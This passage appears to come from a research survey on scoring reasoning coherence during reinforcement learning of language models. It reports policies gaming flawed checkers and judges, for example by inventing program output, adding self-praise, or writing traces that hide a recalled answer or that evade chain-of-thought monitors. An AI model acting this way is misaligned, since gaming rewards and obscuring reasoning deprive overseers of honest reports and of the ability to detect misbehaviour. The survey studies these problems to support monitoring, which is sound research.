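Accepting near misses led to a plateau. By about step 50 the checker was accepting almost every wrong answer, so the policy received nearly equal rewards and had little to learn from. The plateau scores may also overstate the benefit of training. The untrained Qwen model scored 53.3% at a lower sampling temperature, so part of its rise from 20.6% to 64.3% could come from less random sampling.

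The two keywords had such different effects because each came with its own way of writing. A policy rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start and then usually did the arithmetic correctly, while a policy rewarded for "python" wrote something resembling a program and made up the program's output instead of doing the arithmetic.

To measure this difference, Egashira and colleagues defined a trigger's conditional advantage:

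C(t) = average of A*ᵢ over the responses that contain trigger t

Here A*ᵢ is the advantage that a perfect checker would give response i. C(t) is positive if responses with the trigger tend to be better than those without it, and negative if they tend to be worse. The researchers then trained about 60 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these phrases illustrate the pattern.

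| Phrase | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | True reward after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |

Phrases associated with good responses spread and caused a plateau, whether or not they were common at first. Those associated with bad responses caused a collapse if they were common and tended to die out if they were rare. A trigger has no effect if the policy never produces it. For example, an instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote "python" during training, and it learned as if the checker were perfect.

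The checker's error rate before training did not predict how well the policy turned out. A checker that accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it produced a worse policy. The policy probably learned to guess consistently high or low.

A trigger that works only some of the time is much less harmful. When "python" was accepted 80% of the time, training was slow but did not fully collapse, and at 50% it was close to normal. This may be because, at 50%, the trigger earns 0.5 on average while a right answer earns 1, so using the trigger becomes a disadvantage once the group's average reward passes 0.5. On questions the policy can't answer, the trigger still earns more on average than a wrong answer.

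The same reasoning suggests that, for coherence, a phrase such as "it follows that" would cause a plateau if it usually accompanies sound steps. A trait that replaces the steps, such as a confident claim with no support, is more likely to cause a collapse. Nobody has repeated the experiment with a coherence judge.

### Keeping a trusted check in charge

Egashira and colleagues also tried using the perfect checker on some steps and the flawed one on the rest. Using the perfect checker on one step in ten was enough to remove most of the plateau, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required it on every second step. In most cases the policy kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct answers.

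Answer accuracy plays a similar role in a composite reward. But when every response in a group is correct, a trait that the judge over-credits can spread freely. Removing accuracy from the reward is riskier. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which a process reward model supplied the whole reward, and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's score on GSM8K fell from 71.11% to 31.16%.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) therefore consults a process reward model only when every sampled answer to a question is wrong. This is common on hard questions. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, it happened on 45.6% of the questions in MATH, a set of competition problems, and on 39.9% even after one pass of ordinary GRPO. In these groups, the method credits each step with its own score plus the scores of all later steps in the trace, then normalises these sums across the group. Agrawal and colleagues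 report that average accuracy over six benchmarks rose by about 20% for this model and 12% for a 7-billion-parameter one.

They also prove that the advantages stay the same if a policy learns a trick that shifts or rescales all the summed scores for a question equally. Ordinary GRPO already has this protection when a judge supplies the whole reward. The protection doesn't cover a trait that appears in only some of the responses, as a trait does while it is spreading.

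Length could be one such trait. Suppose the process reward model gives 0.8 to every step in two failed traces, one with two steps and one with four. The first step gets an advantage of +1.72 in the longer trace and −0.16 in the shorter one. The difference comes only from the number of steps that follow. A developer could test whether this encourages padding by tracking the number of steps in failed traces.

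VeriGate also does nothing about Miracle Steps, because it ignores the process reward model's scores once any answer is right. *GRPO-CARE* (Chen, Ge and colleagues, 2025) does the opposite and rewards good reasoning only when the answer is correct. The paper reports that after ordinary GRPO, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to answer questions about videos gave reasoning that matched its answer only 57.9% of the time. In one case, the model proposed moving a golf ball to the tee in its reasoning, but its answer was to hit the ball with a club.

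Chen and colleagues use a slowly updated copy of the policy to read the reasoning and estimate the probability of the right answer. Correct responses get a bonus if this probability is high compared with others in the group. A cap on the probability removes the incentive to push it ever higher. On the hardest of three test sets, accuracy rose from 46.7% with ordinary GRPO to 53.4%. They call this 6.7-point increase a 6.7% gain, so the 24.5% gain they report in consistency is probably also in percentage points, which would bring consistency to about 82%.

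Limiting the bonus to correct answers prevents the policy from earning it with consistent but wrong reasoning, but does not make it a good measure of coherence. The score measures only the link between the trace and the answer. A Miracle Step, where the trace suddenly states the right answer, makes that answer very probable, so it could earn the full bonus even if the links between steps are missing.

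### Preferences that a policy can discover

Coherence judges have more in common with the language models that grade open-ended answers against a rubric than with answer checkers. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave such a judge known biases:

reward = original judge's score + 0.5 × b

where b is 1 if a second judge detects a chosen property and 0 otherwise. The four properties were particular words, phrases of blessing, self-praise and a particular output format. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with each bias on two datasets, one about following instructions and one about health.

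The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight runs, where the total reward kept rising while the original judge's score levelled off or fell. The two exceptions were blessings in the instruction data and the output format in the health data. The researchers suspect that both were too rare for the policy to discover in time.

Exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. To explain the difference, Wang and colleagues calculated an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, comparing how often the property appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses. Within each dataset, the bias with the highest ratio was always exploited first. Exploitation began by step 116 when the ratio was 1.02 or 1.09, and after step 450 when it was 0.53 or 0.57. This agrees with the work on conditional advantage, since a property that accompanies good responses spreads along with them. But this pattern rests on only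 six runs, and the two runs without exploitation have no starting step to compare.

The damage varied with the bias. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, the untrained model scored 42.8, and training without an added bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the self-praise bias lowered the score to 36.1, while training with the word bias raised it to only 44.4. A fixed bonus of 0.5 is probably a stronger and more reliable incentive than most natural biases, so six out of eight is not a good estimate of the chance that a natural bias causes trouble.

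A coherence judge might over-credit several properties of a trace, but the direct evidence is thin.

| Property | What researchers have measured | What is still conjecture |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy format | In *Judging the Judges*, four of five judges preferred formatted text with the same content. Wang and colleagues' policy exploited an injected format bias on one of two datasets. | That coherence judges have this preference and policies exploit it |
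| Confident tone | Confident wording made Park and colleagues' human readers less likely to report an error. Wang and colleagues' policy exploited an injected taste for self-praise on both datasets. | That a judge mistakes confidence for coherence |
| Connectives such as "therefore" | No direct test in the studies covered here | That a connective can hide a missing premise |
| Restatement | Averaging the similarity of neighbouring steps gives a repeated sentence the highest score. | That model-based judges also reward repetition |

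The best evidence that a policy exploits a judge's preference for certain wording comes from process reward models. Gupta and Joshi report that Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained a policy with GRPO against one of these models and then rephrased its responses. About 43% of the gain in reward disappeared. If the rephrasing preserved the reasoning, that part of the gain came from the wording. The other 57% may not reflect better reasoning, because rephrasing would not remove errors, such as unnecessary steps, that the reward model might also reward. Rephrasing the policy's responses from before training in the same way would show how much the rephrasing itself lowers the reward.

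Model-based judges can also pass responses that contain no real reasoning, and Gupta and Joshi note that larger judges are not reliably safer.

### Paying only for useful reasoning

If a judge rewards wording that looks good, one remedy is to check whether the trace helps anyone. Han, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Is Not Enough*, train one model, the planner, to write reasoning for a second model, the executor, which never changes. Their method, TraceLift, gives each trace the reward

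R = 0.5 × success + 0.5 × quality × uplift

Success is 1 if the executor produces a correct result with the trace. Quality is a trained reward model's score from 0 to 1, based on rubrics that include the coherence of the steps. Uplift is the executor's success rate with the trace minus its success rate without it.

Suppose the executor succeeds 75% of the time with the trace and 50% without it, an uplift of 0.25. A trace with a quality score of 0.9 then earns a bonus of 0.11, and one with a score of 0.3 earns 0.04. A trace that doesn't change the success rate earns no bonus, whatever its quality.

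Han and colleagues compared this with training on the executor's success alone, averaging three runs.

| Model | Mathematics, success only | Mathematics, TraceLift | Code, success only | Code, TraceLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.72% | 69.23% | 52.28% | 54.89% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 22.13% | 23.82% | 32.49% | 34.45% |
| Qwen3-4B | 71.50% | 72.34% | 65.88% | 68.32% |

The gains are consistent, though small for some models. They are gains in the executor's results and don't establish that the traces became more coherent. This comparison also can't separate the effect of the quality score from that of the uplift.

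Multiplying the uplift by the quality score does not always reward coherence. If the executor always solves a question unaided, the uplift cannot be positive, so the planner gets no reward for a clear explanation. If the trace makes the executor do worse, a high quality score increases the penalty, so a muddled trace is penalized less than a clear one. A trace that gives the executor the answer would have a large uplift, and only a low quality score could reduce its reward.

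### Judges that fill in what is missing

Real judges make errors even when experimenters don't add them. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science questions, each with its own list of criteria. The training judges were GPT-4o-mini, which was weak, and GPT-OSS-120B, which was strong. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same responses, but its grades did not affect the reward.

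Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the judge had newly credited since the last check. They counted a new credit as wrong if all three panel members rejected it, and weighted each criterion by its importance.

| | Weak judge | Strong judge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong share of new credits, medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| Wrong share of new credits, science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

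The weak judge's reward kept climbing while the panel's levelled off, so the wrong credits were accumulating. The rise in the wrong share of new credits from 39% to 65% is not enough to show exploitation, because the same rise would occur if the judge made 39 wrong new credits at every check while the right ones fell from 61 to 21. On HealthBench, which was not used in training, the policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each setting only once, but policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters followed the same pattern.

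In 34.6% of the 53,447 wrong credits, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it. Sometimes it inferred a missing claim from the context, and sometimes it accepted a claim without the reason the criterion asked for. A coherence judge that did this would pass trace C of the pens problem by supplying the subtraction itself. In another 36.0%, the response met only part of a criterion, and in the rest it was too loosely related to the criterion. The strong judge made about a seventh as many mistakes, in nearly the same proportions.

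Using a stronger judge does not correct the flaws in a poor rubric. After medical training with the strong judge, the panel of three models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Criteria that rewarded including something made up 90.2% of the rubric's weight. A coherence rubric that only checks whether each premise is present could similarly produce traces full of premises that no step needs.

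Xiong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CoRA*, have a judge ask directly how well the reasoning supports the chosen answer. The judge sees the question, the options and some background knowledge, but not the correct answer, so it can't simply reward traces that reach it. Its rubric covers the use of evidence, the coherence of the inferences and the step from the reasoning to the answer. The reward is

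R = A(1 + λT) − γ(1 − A)C − β max(C − Q, 0)

where A is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, C is the probability that the policy gives its chosen option, and Q is the judge's support score. T is high when support and confidence are both high and close together. The last term penalises confidence that exceeds the support.

For a wrong answer, the first term disappears but the last one remains, so the policy can reduce its penalty by making the wrong answer look better supported. Results for Gemma 2 9B on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, suggest that this may happen. A judge that was not used in training put average support at 82.6% after ordinary GRPO and 94.5% after CoRA, while accuracy was nearly the same, at 54.6% and 55.6%. Even if every right answer had full support, the wrong answers must have averaged at least 88% after CoRA, compared with at least 62% after ordinary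 GRPO.

A model can argue reasonably for a wrong answer, so a high support score isn't necessarily a judging error. But the rubric also covers medical facts, and human readers would need to check whether those arguments deserve their scores. Xiong and colleagues did not compare the judge with people, and they trained on only 200 questions per dataset. Using three judges for evaluation makes it less likely that the policy learned only what the training judge rewards, but all three could share a weakness.

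### Why early accuracy figures go out of date

A judge's error rate applies to a particular set of traces, and training changes the traces. Training can make a judge less accurate by spreading a trigger, but a judge can also get worse without being exploited. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of a judge that had no reference answer. The share of wrong responses it caught fell from 68% to 17% as the models writing the responses became stronger. If it had rejected 10% of right responses throughout, its J would have dropped from 0.58 to 0.07. Stronger models make fewer obvious mistakes, so their remaining mistakes are harder to detect.

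The same judge also made more false rejections on harder questions, rejecting 49.0% of correct responses to the hardest quarter of the problems but only 0.6% to the easiest quarter. A developer who moves to harder questions during training would therefore get more false rejections, even if the policy did not change. Gupta and Joshi also report that a process reward model trained once, in advance, lost accuracy as reinforcement learning went on.

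These findings mostly concern correctness, but a coherence judge could drift in the same way, since a policy that no longer leaves obvious gaps in its reasoning may still leave subtle ones.

### A routine for checking the judge

A developer can detect much of this by measuring both error rates on the policy's own traces at the start and end of training. People label a sample of the traces for coherence without seeing the judge's verdicts. The sample should include plenty of both passed and failed traces, because one kind may be rare. Let q be the judge's overall pass rate, x the share of passed traces that people find incoherent, and y the share of failed traces that people find incoherent. Then

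false acceptance rate = qx / (qx + (1 − q)y)

false rejection rate = (1 − q)(1 − y) / ((1 − q)(1 − y) + q(1 − x))

The figures below are invented.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate, q | 50% | 90% |
| Incoherent among passed traces, x | 10% | 10% |
| Incoherent among failed traces, y | 90% | 50% |
| False acceptance rate | 10% | 64% |
| False rejection rate | 10% | 6% |
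| J | 0.80 | 0.30 |

By the end of training, the judge passes nearly two thirds of incoherent traces. A developer who looked only at passed traces would miss the increase, because 90% of them are coherent both at the start and at the end. Small samples make the estimate rough. If the 10% incoherent share of passed traces comes from a sample of 200, the true share could easily be 6% or 14%, which would put the final false acceptance rate at 52% or 72%. The same people should label the early and late traces, mixed together, so that a change in their standards is not mistaken for a change in the judge.

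Between these two measurements, a second judge can score the traces at each checkpoint without contributing to the reward. If the training judge's scores rise while the second judge's stay flat or fall, that is a reason to stop training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes this check for mathematical answers, with GPT-4o grading responses to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint. The reward from one fine-tuned judge diverged from GPT-4o's assessment after about 450 steps.

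The second judge should come from a different model family. It should sometimes compare whole traces without the rubric, since Mahmoud and colleagues' panel missed the loss of quality when it used a rubric. Rephrasing a sample of traces before scoring them would test whether the scores depend on wording. Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a signal that needs no second judge. The policy writes responses with the rubric in its prompt, and software measures the probability the policy would assign to those responses without the rubric. In their runs, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, but they did not test it on coherence.

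If both judges overrate the same trait, their scores will rise together, and only comparison with human labels will reveal the problem. The second judge also becomes less independent if the developer keeps using it to choose between checkpoints or settings, so the developer should reserve a final set of human labels that is not used for those choices.

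## Whether reasoning text should be scored during training

Supporters of rewarding coherence argue that a reward based only on the answer does not measure the reasoning, that right answers often follow flawed reasoning, and that coherent reasoning is easier to check. They also hope that a model trained to write coherent reasoning will do better on new questions. Critics reply that coherent text may have little to do with how the model reached its answer, and that rewarding the appearance of good reasoning may make the text less informative.

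### What an answer reward teaches

An answer reward doesn't read the trace, but it still changes it, because GRPO applies the same advantage to the trace and the answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that the change is for the better. They call a trace correct if it is logically accurate and complete, which combines validity with much of coherence. For a given question, let p be the share of traces that are correct, α the chance that a correct trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that a flawed trace does. Their theorem assumes that

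α > β

They name this assumption "logical coherence", although it concerns the link between reasoning and answers, not the links between steps. They also assume a large group of responses whose rewards are not all equal. The expected advantages are then

correct trace: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ

flawed trace: −p(α − β) / σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. The first is positive and the second negative, so the average update makes correct reasoning more likely.

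This is the earlier result about random judge errors, with the answer check as the judge of the reasoning. Its false acceptance rate is β, its false rejection rate is 1 − α, and its J is α − β. A developer considering a coherence judge should therefore ask whether it separates sound from flawed reasoning better than the answer check already does.

The theorem's weakness is that it averages over all flawed traces. Suppose half the traces are correct, and that correct traces reach the right answer 90% of the time (α = 0.9) and flawed ones 30% (β = 0.3). Correct traces then get an average advantage of +0.61 and flawed ones −0.61. But a flawed trace that happens to reach the right answer gets +0.82, and a flawed habit that is right 80% of the time averages +0.41, so training reinforces it. Once the policy answers 95% of attempts correctly, the same habit averages −0.69 and training starts to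 discourage it. A shortcut that is always right on the training questions, such as recalling a memorised answer, never gets a negative average advantage. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail this way when biases from earlier training lead to right answers by coincidence.

### Correct reasoning after answer-only training

Wen and colleagues tested their claim with a measure called CoT-Pass@K. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K responses has the right answer. CoT-Pass@K also requires the same response to have correct reasoning. If a model writes ten responses, and four have the right answer but only one of those four has correct reasoning, its Pass@5 is 98% and its CoT-Pass@5 is 50%.

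They compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version that other researchers had trained by scoring only its answers. On Pass@K, the original model caught up with the trained one as K increased, then overtook it. This pattern had led some researchers to conclude that such training only makes existing abilities easier to sample. On CoT-Pass@K, the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams at every K up to 1,024. Its advantage was less clear on two easier sets of problems and absent on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

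A judge model with 8 billion parameters decided which traces were correct. Wen and colleagues ran it several times on each trace, reported results under lenient and strict voting rules, and checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. False acceptances are unlikely to explain the gap, because they would mostly help the original model, which reached more of its right answers by flawed reasoning. False rejections could explain part of it if the judge was biased against the original model's style, and voting would not remove a bias present in every run. Each exam also has only 30 questions.

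The training run by Wen and colleagues supports both sides of the argument. Among right answers, the share with correct reasoning rose from the start, and CoT-Pass@K on AIME 2024 improved within 20 training steps. But on the easier training questions, nearly all the answers were right after 180 steps, while a substantial fraction of their reasoning traces were still flawed. The theorem would predict this, since a group in which every answer is right has no differences in reward to learn from. They call for methods that reward correct reasoning more directly.

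Training on answer rewards can still improve a model's reasoning, even though the rewards don't score it. Studies of smaller models by Samineni and colleagues and by Palandye and colleagues had conflicting results, so the size of this benefit is uncertain. Adding a coherence component to the reward can help most on questions that the policy already answers correctly, but judge noise also has its largest effect on those questions under ordinary GRPO.

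### Easier checking and better generalisation

A trace with every step written out is easier to check than one with gaps. Someone reading trace C of the pens problem has to reconstruct the subtraction before checking it, and reconstructing the missing steps in a long proof could take hours. Stated errors are also easier to notice than omissions. Park and colleagues' readers reported an added contradiction far more often than an omitted step.

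This benefit depends on how the policy fills the gap. The reader can check the step if the policy supplies the one it needed, but a smooth sentence that merely satisfies the judge gives the reader more text and less reason to be suspicious. Because judges are poor at detecting missing steps, the smooth sentence may be easier to learn.

The evidence that coherent traces generalise better is weak. *TRACE* helped much less on a different kind of question than on questions like those in training, and Palandye and colleagues' most accurate policy produced the least orderly traces. Wen and colleagues showed that correct reasoning carried over to new exams, but they rewarded only answers, so they did not test whether also rewarding reasoning would help. A fair test would train two policies to the same accuracy on the same questions, one with a coherence component in its reward, and compare them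 on unfamiliar problems.

### Coherent text and the process behind it

A coherent trace can be unfaithful to the process that produced the answer. A model that has memorized the answer to the pens problem could write "I remember this problem, and the answer is 9", or it could write trace A. With a composite reward that gives coherence a weight of 0.5, the admission gets a reward of 1.0 if its coherence score is zero, and trace A gets 1.5. In a group with two of each, the advantage is −1 for the admissions and +1 for the copies of trace A.

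The policy will learn to write derivations. It may come to rely on them, which would be an improvement, or it may keep recalling the answer and add a derivation afterwards. The text and the reward are the same in both cases, and readers no longer see the admission that the answer was recalled.

This matters because developers increasingly read traces, or have other models read them, to understand why a model acts as it does. Researchers call a trace monitorable if a reader can use it to detect misbehaviour or predict other properties of the model's behaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) argues that reasoning text may contain information that a model's outputs do not, because training rewards outputs that leave it out. If training also scored the reasoning, the reasoning could come to omit that information too.

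### Measuring legibility and coverage

Developers can track how readable traces are without rewarding readability in training. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, propose two scores for this, each from 0 to 4. Legibility measures whether the person who asked the question could follow the text, which must be in the language of the question. Coverage measures whether that person could get from the trace to the answer without adding any non-trivial reasoning. Coverage is close to coherence, but it specifies who the reader is, which most coherence rubrics don't.

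Their instructions to the judge include example scores for a problem about a right triangle with sides of 3 and 4. A trace that says only "I must compute sqrt(25) = 5" gets 2 for coverage. One that shows all the arithmetic but doesn't mention Pythagoras's theorem gets 3. A complete derivation in German gets 4 for coverage but 0 for legibility, because the question was in English.

Researchers at Google DeepMind score reasoning traces only when the model answers a hard question correctly. They argue that the model has to work through a hard question in writing. It may not need the trace for an easy question, so the text could be a justification written after the fact. They leave out wrong answers because a confused trace may only show that the question was too difficult.

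Emmons and colleagues checked the judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, by damaging good traces. Encoding the text or replacing its words with nonsense lowered the legibility score to between 0 and 50% of the maximum, and deleting paragraphs or an important step lowered the coverage score. They then scored undamaged traces from five models.

| Model | Legibility | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.81% | 99.38% |
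| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.94% | 97.89% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.71% | 96.71% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.20% | 98.14% |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.33% | 95.27% |

These scores are reassuring about obvious problems such as gibberish or a missing derivation. They are much weaker evidence that the traces are faithful, which Emmons and colleagues say they do not measure. Judges also tend to overlook missing steps, so the coverage scores may be too high.

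Emmons and colleagues advise against using the scores as a training objective because of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it. Their rubric gives full marks for coverage to a trace that admits to a random guess on a multiple-choice question, since it has hidden nothing. That rule makes sense for evaluation, but if the score were a reward, a policy could earn full marks by claiming to have guessed. The scores would also provide little training signal. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average implies that at least 97.5% of its traces got the maximum for coverage, so in most groups every trace would get the same score.

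### What happens when training grades the trace

Yan and Hewitt (2026), in *Reward Misspecification Degrades Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, cite studies in which models learned to obscure their reasoning, either under pressure from a monitor that read it or because the reward for the trace conflicted with the reward for the output. Unlike such a monitor, a coherence component penalises gaps rather than particular subjects. It also seldom conflicts with the answer reward, since careful working usually helps a model get the answer right. The two conflict when the policy has an effective shortcut, as in the example of the remembered answer.

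Leaving the trace ungraded does not guarantee that it stays informative. In one of Yan and Hewitt's tests, the prompt asked for a response within a word limit, but a faulty reward gave credit only to responses that exceeded it. The reward did not depend on the traces. All three models learned to exceed the limit every time, sometimes writing three times as much as the prompt allowed, while their traces mostly discussed how to stay within it. Across this task and two others, a monitor that read the traces flagged only 18% of the responses that exploited the faulty reward.

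Coherence scoring would not have helped here, because a judge that checked only the links between steps would find nothing wrong with such a trace. A judge that compared the trace with the output could detect the mismatch, but rewarding agreement between them would create the kind of conflict described above. Yan and Hewitt had more success when they had a language model describe what the reward seemed to favour and added that description to the prompts during training. The traces then described the real reward more openly, and monitorability rose by an average of 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

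Some rewards on the trace are meant to make the model more open about what influenced its answer. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) adds something to the prompt that may influence the answer and uses GRPO to encourage the model to disclose that influence. In one call, a judge model sees only the answer and checks whether it matches the expected outcome. In a separate call, the judge sees only the trace and checks whether it cites the influence as a reason and commits to that outcome. This works as a reward because the researchers know what they added. A coherence judge has no such record, so it cannot tell an honest account of what influenced the answer from an invented one.

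Accidents at two companies provide some evidence from much larger models. OpenAI discovered that some of its automated graders had been able to read the reasoning traces of models in training, as Redwood Research discusses in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*. The affected grader scored 1.5% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's responses. OpenAI found that access to the traces had no easily measurable effect on the rewards, and that the monitorability score stayed fairly constant over the affected training. It also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the score.

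Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI that serious damage was unlikely, but pointed out that the tests could miss a change in something the models rarely write. OpenAI had also run experiments in which graders read the traces, and found no substantial change in the properties it examined, even though all but one of the experiments affected more responses than the accidents did. Redwood Research considered this compelling evidence about properties such as how confident the text sounds, but less compelling about rare ones.

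These results don't show that deliberately adding a coherence component to the reward is safe. OpenAI's graders happened to see some traces, which hardly affected their scores, whereas a coherence judge scores the text of every trace. The most relevant experiment would train the same model with and without a coherence component and measure monitorability in both versions. No such experiment seems to have been published.

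### What developers do

In September 2026, OpenAI published guidelines for reinforcement learning. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, automated graders should not be able to see a model's step-by-step reasoning under these guidelines, so that models do not learn to evade monitoring. This would rule out a coherence component in its usual form, where a grader reads the reasoning and scores it. OpenAI describes the guidelines as its current best practices and expects them to change.

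OpenAI does score traces for evaluation. It reports monitorability results in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models, and has added them to the cards of older models back to o3. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it evaluates monitorability both during training and before deployment. Its earlier report, *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, concluded that reinforcement learning at the scale then in use did not appear to reduce monitorability meaningfully. Yan and Hewitt's result is a reason to keep measuring it, since a faulty output reward could still cause harm.

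Anthropic has had similar accidents. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of reasoning traces to the reward function and affected Claude Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, smaller error of the same kind also affected Opus 4.6. Developers who forbid graders from seeing traces therefore also need software that checks whether graders can see them. OpenAI found its own cases after building such software.

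DeepSeek-AI, by contrast, trained DeepSeek-R1 with the language-consistency reward from the first section, which measures the share of a trace's words that are in the target language. It accepted a slight loss of performance because the traces were easier to read. The loss suggests that mixing languages sometimes helped the model. If so, the reward made the text more readable by moving it away from the way the model worked best.

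This reward is still a much milder intervention than a coherence score. Its formula doesn't depend on the trace's content, so it doesn't reward the policy for hiding a guess or sounding more confident. It also doesn't discourage Miracle Steps. Emmons and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1 still occasionally switched to Chinese despite the reward.

### Evaluation, filtering and explanations

Using the score only for evaluation avoids most of the objections. The policy receives no reward from the judge, so it can't learn to exploit the judge's errors, and the developer can still use the score to detect when traces are getting worse. Using the score to choose which version of a model to keep can still favor versions that benefit from the judge's errors, but choosing among eight versions gives far less scope for this than training on thousands of graded responses. Evaluation does not repair flawed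 reasoning, so the developer has to change the questions, the answer checker or the training data.

Filtering training data acts on the reasoning itself, but the judge scores each trace only once, before training. The judge in the earlier example is always right except that it passes incoherent traces with tidy summaries. If 500 of 1,000 traces are coherent and 25 of the others end with such a summary, the filter keeps 525 traces, of which 4.8% are flawed. The policy can't adapt to the judge during filtering, so the damage is limited. The risk is greater on hard questions where no trace is coherent, because every trace that passes is flawed. People could check those cases by hand.

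Wen and colleagues support this approach because they think imitating good traces is an efficient way to teach correct reasoning. But filtering doesn't fully answer the concern about monitoring. A reader commenting on Redwood Research's review suggests that training a model to imitate traces could teach it that reasoning should look nice, even if it would otherwise have reasoned more openly. The reader guesses that this matters little if the imitation comes before reinforcement learning. Redwood Research adds that a model trained on an earlier model's outputs may inherit faults in that model's traces.

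A third possibility is to reward only the explanation shown to users. The model reasons in a trace that no grader reads, then writes an explanation that a coherence judge scores along with the answer. This removes direct training pressure from the trace and gives users a text they can follow and check, which is mostly what they want from coherence. But the model can still exploit the judge's errors, so the explanations could become smooth and misleading. Users would also need to know that an explanation is not a record of how the model found the answer.

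Scoring the explanation would still put some pressure on the trace, because GRPO also reinforces the reasoning that came before a highly rated explanation. Redwood Research calls this effect spillover and thinks it may well matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. A developer could check for spillover by measuring monitorability before and after adding the reward.

Keeping the trace ungraded also makes the explanation easier to check. If the explanation includes a derivation of the 81 in the pens problem but the trace goes straight to the answer, the model probably constructed the derivation for the reader. Rewarding both texts for coherence would encourage the model to put the derivation in the trace too, so comparing them would no longer show whether it was constructed for the reader.
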